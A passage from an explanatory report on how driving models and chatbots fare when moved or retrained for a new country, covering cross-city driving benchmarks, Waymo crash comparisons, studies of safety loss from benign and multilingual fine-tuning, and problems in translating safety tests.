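*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) repeats the move from Boston to Singapore with SparseDrive, a planner that also learns to detect objects and map the road. Trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, it had a displacement error of 0.61 metres there. The results in three districts of Singapore were:

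| District | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The displacement error roughly doubled, whereas Swin's had risen almost tenfold. The collision rate rose by half a percentage point, from 0.01 per cent in Boston to 0.51 per cent in Holland Village, which is less than a tenth of Swin's increase. The 51-fold ratio between the two rates means little, because 0.01 per cent of some 3,000 plans is less than one plan. The rate also differs fivefold between districts, so a good result in Queenstown would not have been enough to clear the model for Singapore.

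The same experiment tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the images it receives during use. This lowered the collision rate to 0.25 per cent in One-North but only to 0.47 per cent in Holland Village. The method could suit a country that keeps its recordings within its borders, since no data has to leave the car. But if the adaptation changes the model's weights, tests of the original model no longer describe the one on the road. *CityGen* (2026) proposes generating training images in the style of the new city, which avoids collecting local labels but still requires sample images to copy the style from.

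### What makes a new place difficult

A new city changes the streets, weather, light and traffic at once. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied these separately in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They trained driving models mainly on rural roads on dry summer days, then tested them in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. Moving into town and driving at night reduced performance most, by about 31 per cent each. Different road users, such as animals instead of cars, reduced it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain by about 7 per cent.

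National borders are a poor guide to where test results stop applying, because light and road type also vary within a country. A validation in country A's cities by day may predict performance in country B's cities by day better than in A's own villages at night. The effects of different changes also did not simply add up. Some pairs partly cancelled out, while combined changes in season and time of day were particularly harmful. A company therefore cannot work out how its car will drive on a winter night from separate tests at night and in winter.

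A plain model completed an average of 57.2 per cent of its drives in unfamiliar conditions, while versions that used visual features from large general image models completed 84.0 to 88.5 per cent. The best of these needed about 2.4 seconds for each decision, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres. The version that completed 84.0 per cent used DINO features, which come from the same family as the DINOv2 backbones in the New York study. Models with those backbones drove poorly even in their home city. The benefit seems to depend on how a planner uses the features, so a company can't rely on the name of a backbone as evidence that a model will drive well.

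Part of the difficulty is recognising what is on the road. Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) describes a competition the company organised with NVIDIA and the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Teams trained object detectors on about 13,000 frames of traffic video from an American city, with about 150,000 labelled vehicles and people. The hidden test also included a European city. The test contained 14,868 images, according to *DRAFE* (2026), a paper on one of the entries.

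Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The organisers' reference detector scored as follows.

| | American city | European city | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0.517 | 0.294 | −43% |
| All objects, looser match | 0.685 | 0.398 | −42% |
| Large objects | 0.639 | 0.404 | −37% |
| Small objects | 0.094 | 0.042 | −55% |

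The looser matching rule accepts less exact boxes around objects. The score fell by almost the same share under both rules, so the detector was missing or misnaming objects, not just drawing imprecise boxes. The detector was already poor at finding small objects, such as distant pedestrians and cyclists, in the American city.

These were traffic cameras, some high on poles, so the result is about detection, not driving or crashes. Camera position may explain part of the drop. *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), another entrant's paper, notes that the organisers did not disclose how the test images were split between the two cities. Milestone also sells a service for training on local video, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, a team from the Beijing Institute of Technology told the company that improvements on the training city's data did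 not always carry over to the hidden test, much as good results in Boston did not predict results in Singapore.

### Traffic rules

A car can recognise everything at a junction in a new country and still do the wrong thing because the law there is different. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests for this in nine vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. It uses 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. The right answer depends on the country. For example, drivers may often turn right at a red light in China and the United States, but generally not in Japan. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from road signs, number plates and similar clues.

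All the open-source models did much better in some countries than in others, with differences of tens of percentage points on the same type of task. Most errors came from not knowing the local rule, and fewer came from misreading the picture. However, each country's scenes come from a single dataset, so differences in cameras and recording methods may explain some of the gap. The models also answered questions rather than drove, so the results are only indirect evidence of how they would drive.

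When Ma and colleagues gave the models the relevant rule, much of the gap closed. Data localization doesn't prevent this, because a highway code is a public document that can cross any border. But the models applied the rule without checking it against the scene, and their answers became much worse when they were given the wrong rule or had to find the right one in a long document covering several countries. The researchers also trained a model to answer without the rulebook as it would with it, and it then did at least as well as the original model had when given the rule. Models may therefore need less local footage to learn a country's traffic rules than to learn its streets, though a company would still have to test in B that the model applies those rules.

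### Wayve's expansion

Wayve offers the best-known evidence that driving models adapt well to new countries. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company's British model lagged when first used in the United States without American training data. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. These figures come from Wayve, and the magazine does not say what they measure.

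These figures fit the New York results better than they first appear to. If the 40-fold gain is measured from the first American drives to the near-British performance that Wayve reached after those 500 hours, the unadapted model was about 40 times worse in the United States than in Britain. That would mean a large environment effect, nearly cancelled by the retraining effect, as with Swin in Singapore. Wayve reports that its next model, trained on both British and American data, started three times better in Germany than the first had in the United States. By the same rough estimate, it was still about 13 times worse than the British level before any German training.

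Wayve's claim to have driven in 90 cities with one model is stronger, but only some of those cities were new to the model. The company's test fleet had never driven in 62 per cent of them, but carmakers or other partners had supplied a little data for most of those. Wayve lacked any earlier data for only about 13 cities, or 14 per cent of the total. Its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan now puts the total above 500 cities and defines zero-shot as driving without fine-tuning for a particular city. Under that definition, the training data may still include the city. Naeinian's team ruled this out, at least for the driving recordings.

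*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) interprets Wayve's results as transfer to cities that resemble the training data, and says developers still need recordings of human driving from places with very different traffic. Stressing this limit helps the paper promote its own method, which needs no such recordings, but the limit does match Wayve's history in America.

The tour also measured driving performance more than safety. Wayve logged over 10,000 hours with a human supervisor in the car, about half of them in dense urban areas, and gave no figures for crashes or interventions. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 10,000 hours is 300,000 miles. Conventional American vehicles have about 2 crashes per million miles, so they would average fewer than one over that distance. Even a crash-free tour could not have shown that the model was as safe as a human driver,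 let alone in each of the 90 cities.

### Crash rates by city

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas, far enough to compare their actual crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes its rate of crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
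|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest, while human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Waymo also has its highest rate in Los Angeles, not in the cities that are hardest for human drivers. The figure for Atlanta is still uncertain because it is based on about seven crashes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7, so Atlanta's rate could be the lowest or the highest of the five cities.

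This is encouraging evidence that a driving system can keep its safety record when it moves to a new area. But it doesn't separate the environment effect from the retraining effect, because Waymo refines its software as it expands and the published rates pool all the releases. The table gives only the total in the identity, such as +0.30 from Phoenix to Los Angeles. The five areas also have a lot in common, including right-hand traffic and very little snow, and Waymo chose when to enter each of them.

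*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

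| Area | Waymo, police-reportable crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Both analyses favour Waymo overall, but they disagree about San Francisco. In Waymo's figures, the city is the most dangerous of the five areas for human drivers, and Waymo's advantage there is 90 per cent. In the institute's figures, it is the safest of the four, and the advantage is 35 per cent. The analyses cover different crashes and periods, but that does not fully explain the gap. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues calculate a rate of 1.27 per million miles for the area's human drivers, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate.

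The two human benchmarks probably differ mainly because they cover different roads. The institute averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and riskier. Waymo also raised the human rate to account for injuries not reported to the police. Conclusions about the system's performance in San Francisco therefore depend heavily on the choice of human benchmark, which is unrelated to the model's weights.

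Austin was the newest city in the institute's study. Waymo's crash rate there was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles, too few to show whether it was safer than human drivers. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin with about 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 expected from its human benchmark. A developer entering a new country would face the same wait before it could draw firm conclusions from its crash record.

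Crash rates also depend on other drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that in rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the other car hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other car twice. If drivers in B follow more closely than those in A, a self-driving car may be hit more often in B. Retraining can remove only part of that difference, for example by teaching the car to brake earlier and more gently.

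Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places Waymo has yet to enter. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Waymo's American competitors. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

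## How retraining and fine-tuning change a model's safety

Waymo's crash rates pool many software releases, so they don't show how much any one round of retraining changed its cars. Measuring that would require running the same test on several retrained versions. This is practical with small language models, because researchers can retrain one dozens of times and test every copy on the same few hundred requests. Most of the evidence on retraining and safety therefore concerns chatbots, where "safety" mostly means refusing to help with something harmful. A self-driving car's network doesn't refuse requests, but developers train it in much the same way.

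### Why the same recipe can produce different models

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The training program shuffles the examples, processes them in batches, and changes the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a different seed produces different final weights even if the code and data are identical.

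Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so less of the process is random than in training from scratch. Studies of harmless fine-tuning mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra weights to adjust them. The random seed still sets the starting values of the extra weights and the order of the training examples.

This matters because the resulting models often behave differently, as Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training task is underspecified when many different models solve it equally well. The team trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests that resembled real use. For example, copies of a model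 that detects eye disease differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

A company that repeats its recipe in B and gets the usual score on its standard test has therefore learned little about how the new model handles rare situations. Language models with similar standard scores can also differ in other ways. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) used continued pretraining, which further trains a model to predict text, in this case in a new language. Versions trained with and without some English predicted the new language about equally well, but those trained with English did better on tasks in that language, by more than 7 points for a Llama 2 model in Basque. The versions differed in their training data as well as their weights, but a developer who checked only how well they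 predicted text would have missed the gap in task performance.

Retraining can also overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) attributes the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning to this effect. A set of maths problems, for example, contains no examples of refusing to help with a crime, so training on it can change the weights behind refusals without raising the measured error. Retraining can weaken ordinary skills too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes an earlier project in which continued pretraining improved models' Japanese while their English scores fell.

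### Five runs of each recipe

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Those models are now long out of date. Researchers usually ran such experiments only once, so nobody knew how much of the change was due to chance.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained each model separately on two English collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, none about safety. The team ran each combination of model and collection five times with different seeds. Each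 run went through the data five times, and the team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every pass. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment brought the total to 150.

The researchers then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test, which covers 44 topics from insults to terrorism. Another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmfulness score, which is the share of requests judged as fulfilled, rose substantially for both models on both datasets.

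How much the score rose depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama scored 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The seed may not explain the whole difference, because the models also chose their words partly at random in this test. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint also gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

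A retraining effect measured from one run is partly due to chance. If a company tries two local datasets once each and gets 0.73 with one and 0.82 with the other, it cannot conclude that the first dataset is safer. This is less of a problem for the version it sells, because it can test those exact weights as often as it likes. But the results may not hold for the next version, even if the company retrains the same way on the same data.

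Fraser and colleagues also tested what caused the rise in harmfulness by fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. The training procedure was the same, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than before fine-tuning. So most of the damage came from new material in the answers, not from the fine-tuning procedure. The new material may include format as well as content, since people's answers differ from the model's in both.

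A company retrains its model in B because B's data contain something the model has not learned, but that new material may also weaken the model's safety. Data that only repeat what the model knows would do less harm, but there would be little reason to train on them. The company may therefore want to check first whether its model needs local training. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, adapted nine language models to Québec French and found that the benefit depended strongly on how well a model already knew the dialect. They did not test safety, but a company whose model already performs well in B could skip the retraining and avoid the risk.

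The Canadian results are limited because both models are tiny by current standards and all the requests were in English. The judge also counted some harmless answers as fulfilled requests. For example, when a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama made a vague remark about the economy, which the judge marked as unsafe.

GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, became less harmful after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's online service. OpenAI's log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the fine-tuning process. A company that has to fine-tune inside B would need to provide its own safeguards.

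### Testing the version a developer would choose

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up from the Canadian group, objects that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily. In practice, developers try several settings and keep the version that does its new job best. The team therefore fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, picked the most accurate version of each, and tested these versions on 1,840 unsafe requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic judge, marked as harmful.

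| Fine-tuning task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Except on the multiple-choice task, fine-tuning changed the harmfulness rates of the two 8B models by less than 3 points. Qwen 4B started with by far the highest rate and became safer on three of the four tasks. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. A test after the first pass would therefore have overstated the damage in the version a developer would use. The team does not know why safety recovers. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech models, similarly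 distinguishes temporary drops during fine-tuning from lasting forgetting.

The high multiple-choice figures for Qwen are misleading. After training on questions that required a single letter as the answer, the models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. These labels reflected the models' lost ability to write a sensible answer rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether answers are coherent alongside any safety score.

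The two Canadian studies seem to disagree about the effect of longer training. In the first, harmfulness kept rising or stayed high with each pass through the training data, whereas in the second it usually fell again. This is probably partly because they used different judges. The first study counted any answer that complied with the request, while the second mainly used a judge that checks for harmful content. When the second study applied both judges to Llama 1B after training on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and fifth passes while harmfulness fell. Results also depend on the requests used. After maths training, Llama 8B scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests. An assessor comparing an old score with a new one therefore needs to know that both come from the same judge and the same requests.

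### Adapting a model to a new language

Most regional versions of a chatbot use a different language from the original. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects safety across 357 models. They wrote 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs in English with an AI model's help and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models on each language separately, with three random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the fine-tuning language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that three of the models complied with before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

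| Model | Fine-tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

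The same harmless data made Gemma and Llama more compliant in English and Qwen less so. Qwen may not have become safer, because it also became less willing to answer ordinary requests, and the researchers suspect that its abilities were collapsing. After training in Hindi, Llama became less safe in English but safer in Hindi, so a developer that tested only in Hindi would have reported an improvement. The improvement in Hindi depended on the settings. When the team weakened the adjustment, Llama's compliance in Hindi rose slightly, from 23.0 to 25.3 per cent.

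An English test alone can also mislead in the opposite direction, by missing a loss of safety in another language. Gemma 3 4B generally became safer in English after training in other languages, but after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. General ability did not reliably indicate safety either, because scores on a short knowledge test rose with compliance in some models and fell in others. A regional version that works well in its new language may still have lost some of its safety.

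The effects were smaller in larger models, though a smaller experiment on models with 8 to 14 billion weights still found mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English, while two Qwen models became less compliant. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger, and none of these experiments shows how retraining would affect them.

Safety can decline in a language that is missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2 per cent of its Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9 per cent after. The English rate did not change detectably. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on only English and Chinese examples, the Korean rate was still about 18 per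 cent.

Three Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them. All three confirmed the rise, but found it only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the judge had measured. In a repeat with IBM's Granite 4.1, the judge measured a larger rise, but only two of four readers confirmed it.

The size of the change in the weights did not explain the loss. Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes of the same size to Tiny Aya's weights, and the Korean rate stayed almost the same. An assessor therefore can't judge the safety of a regional version by measuring how far its weights are from the original's. Why the loss was greater in Korean than in English remains unclear.

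### National models built on foreign weights

Developers in several countries have built models on open weights from abroad. Comparing these models with the originals gives a more realistic picture than a short experiment, although the developers changed many things at once. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests a Thai and a Nordic model. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tests the Indonesian model SahabatAI. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers three versions of SEA-LION, a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages. The last two columns give failure rates, so lower is better.

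| Regional model | Built on | Kind of failure | Original | Regional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon (Thai) and Nordic | Llama 3 8B | Successful attacks on refusals | 15.6% | Roughly two to three times as high |
| SahabatAI | Gemma 2 9B | Unsafe answers in formal Indonesian | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| SEA-LION 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Unsafe answers, average of all tests | 14.3% | 11.3% |
| SEA-LION 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Unsafe answers, average of all tests | 9.8% | 10.8% |
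| SEA-LION 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Unsafe answers, average of all tests | 17.1% | 8.6% |

Regional adaptation doesn't have to make a model less safe. The largest SEA-LION model halved the rate of unsafe answers and improved in both English and Southeast Asian languages. SahabatAI and one version of SEA-LION were both adapted from Gemma 2 9B, but one was less safe than the original and the other was safer. Those two results come from different tests, so the comparison is only a rough one.

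The Thai and Nordic models had weaker refusals and gained little to make up for it. On multiple-choice questions about Thailand and Norway, each scored about one point below the original Llama.

It is unclear whether these two models lost their safety or never had it. A company such as Meta first trains a model to predict text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It often releases the weights from both stages. According to *Jais 3*, most language adaptations start from the first-stage weights and add the instruction training afterwards. These weights have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the new developer has to add that training. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either the Thai or the Nordic model.

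An assessor therefore needs to know which weights a regional version started from. Safety tests of Meta's finished chatbot provide little evidence about a model built from the earlier weights, even if both have "Llama" in their names.

### Keeping a model safe during retraining

The developers of these models presumably did not mean to make them less safe. A developer with harmless intentions can test the retrained model and correct it. Other people train models on harmful examples to remove their refusals, which is a separate problem. They will not run safety tests or repair the damage, so the main defence is to control access to the weights and to fine-tuning services.

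The two problems overlap if harmful examples get into an ordinary dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* found that this worsened the loss of safety. Data localization could make such examples harder to catch, because the base model's developer may not be allowed to inspect the local training data from abroad.

One remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the local data. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had written before fine-tuning and added either one or five copies of each to the training set. They compared this with SafeGrad, which constrains the training itself. SafeGrad calculates one change to the weights that would improve performance on the new task and another that would preserve the refusals. Where the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the first change. The table gives the averages of two runs.

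| Training method | Korean answers flagged as harmful | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Five copies of the refusals brought the Korean rate almost back to its original level, but the model also refused more harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a matching harmless one because a model can look safe simply by refusing too much. SafeGrad left more of the damage in place, but the model trained with it refused about as many harmless requests as the original.

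The comparison may overstate how well both remedies work, because the 47 refusals were responses to requests from the same benchmark as the test requests, though not the same ones. Nobody checked the repaired models' answers by hand. Still, mixing in refusals suits a country with strict export rules. The refusals come from the base model and contain no local data, so a company can bring them into B and add them to the training there.

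A developer can also correct the weights after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training, and uses the difference to select which parts of the new fine-tuning to keep. It needs both sets of weights, which a company may not have if it licensed only the finished model.

SafeLoRA's results varied in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who examined the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of each model. For Llama 8B on school maths, the most accurate version cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 68.5 to 49.7 per cent, close to the 45.9 per cent of the model before fine-tuning. On the science task, both SafeLoRA versions of Qwen 8B were less accurate and gave more harmful answers than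 the version with ordinary fine-tuning. Developers therefore cannot assume that a method described as preserving safety will do so for their own models and data.

Some developers may prefer to add a separate round of safety training in the local language. Azmi and colleagues did this with Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model that had given the most unsafe answers in their tests. They fine-tuned it on 2,014 harmful requests in formal Indonesian paired with safe answers. Its unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although the training set contained neither language. None of its scores on six general Indonesian tests fell by as much as one point.

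These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The training and test requests came from the same collection, and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and judged the results. The team did not measure how often the retrained model refused harmless requests.

How much safety a model loses in retraining also depends on its original safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, one taught to give a fixed refusal and the other trained with the paper's own method, NEST. After further training on 7,473 school maths problems, both were less safe, but the NEST version had lost less safety. Two base models with equally good safety scores could therefore lose different amounts of safety when adapted in B, and a developer would have to retrain both to find out.

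Regional versions also need regular updates, and small losses in safety can add up. *SafeAnchor* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on five subjects in turn and, after each one, measured a safety score (higher is safer).

| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples added | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
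| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the model dates from 2023 and the paper's own method comes out best. But even with the two established remedies, which looked adequate after one round, the model lost more than a third of its original score over five rounds. A regulator that accepts each update because it is only slightly less safe than the last could end up approving a model much less safe than the original.

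A company could limit this build-up by starting every regional release from the same tested base model instead of fine-tuning the previous release again. It would then have to repeat the training on all its local data each time, which costs more and requires it to keep those data in B. Each release would also come from a new training run, so it would vary with the random seed.

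## Whether a safety test measures the same thing in another language and country

A company that retrains a model for another country has to test it again, and the test itself usually changes. Someone translates the questions, a different person or program marks the answers, and local law may define harm differently. Any of these differences can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same, in addition to the effects of the environment and retraining.

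Governments have studied this together through their network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the network tested Llama 3.1 405B on maths, reading and general knowledge, according to slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute.

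The second exercise, which ran until early 2025, turned to safety. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. Singapore's institute gave up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which here means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model marked the answers, and so did the institutes' own speakers of each language. Both tested models are now old, so the exercise's findings about testing are more useful than its scores.

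### Translating the prompts

A small translation error can change what a prompt tests. One prompt asked for the English word "Hello" in Spanish, but the Malay version misspelled it as "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word, so the refusal had nothing to do with safety. Another prompt asked for help forging handwriting. The Malay version used a verb that means "copy", which made the request sound more innocent.

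Checking a translation's average quality would probably miss such errors. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models (each a model with particular sampling settings) on 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much harder or easier a particular request became in another language. But a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest changes, so someone has to read every translated request.

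Even an accurate translation can be unrealistic. The Farsi prompts in the joint exercise used formal language, but native speakers may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is very different.

### Different laws, different harms

Some harms depend on the country as well as the language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends adapting tests instead of only translating them. Its example is a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that is low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites earlier work on Chinese models that found risk categories missing from English tests, such as political sensitivity.

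The language of a prompt does not show which country's law applies either. Canada's institute had the Cantonese prompts translated for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts invalid because they treated a lawful request as harmful. T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, for example, has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, but it is protected in Britain until the end of 2035 because copyright there lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A model that prints the whole poem should therefore pass in Canada and fail in Britain. Australia marked the Mandarin answers, and China does not belong to the network, so a good Mandarin score is no evidence that a model complies with Chinese law.

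Rules on political speech differ more sharply. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity and other harms. The European Union has no comparable list of forbidden political content for chatbots. Its AI Act mainly regulates risky uses and developers' duties, and its Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national laws.

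The same answer can correctly get opposite marks in two countries. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of Taiwan's independence. A model that writes the essay probably breaks the Chinese rules, but in the EU the essay is lawful political speech. A refusal would pass in China. It would also be legal in the EU, but it would count against the model there on a test of excessive refusals.

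### Generating the answers

Models do not always answer in the language of the question. In one of the Japanese tests, 62 per cent of the answers were in English, and one model answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English. A Telugu score based on such answers partly measures how the model behaves when it writes in English.

Models can also look safe because they misunderstand the question. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. This safety may not last, since a regional version that has learned better Telugu may understand harmful requests that the original did not. The problem was small in the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They checked the Grok models, which they suspected most, and found that only 2.2 per cent of answers showed that the model had not understood.

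Test results also depend partly on chance. The joint exercise used one run per language, whereas Zhang and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and found that answers varied more in languages with little training data. A single run is therefore least reliable in those languages, where developers already have the least evidence.

Testers also have to specify whether they are testing the model or the whole product. A chatbot often has separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model with and without these filters, because otherwise a tester cannot tell which part failed. If a company uses different filters in B, comparing the two products does not isolate the effect of the new weights.

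### Marking by model and by human

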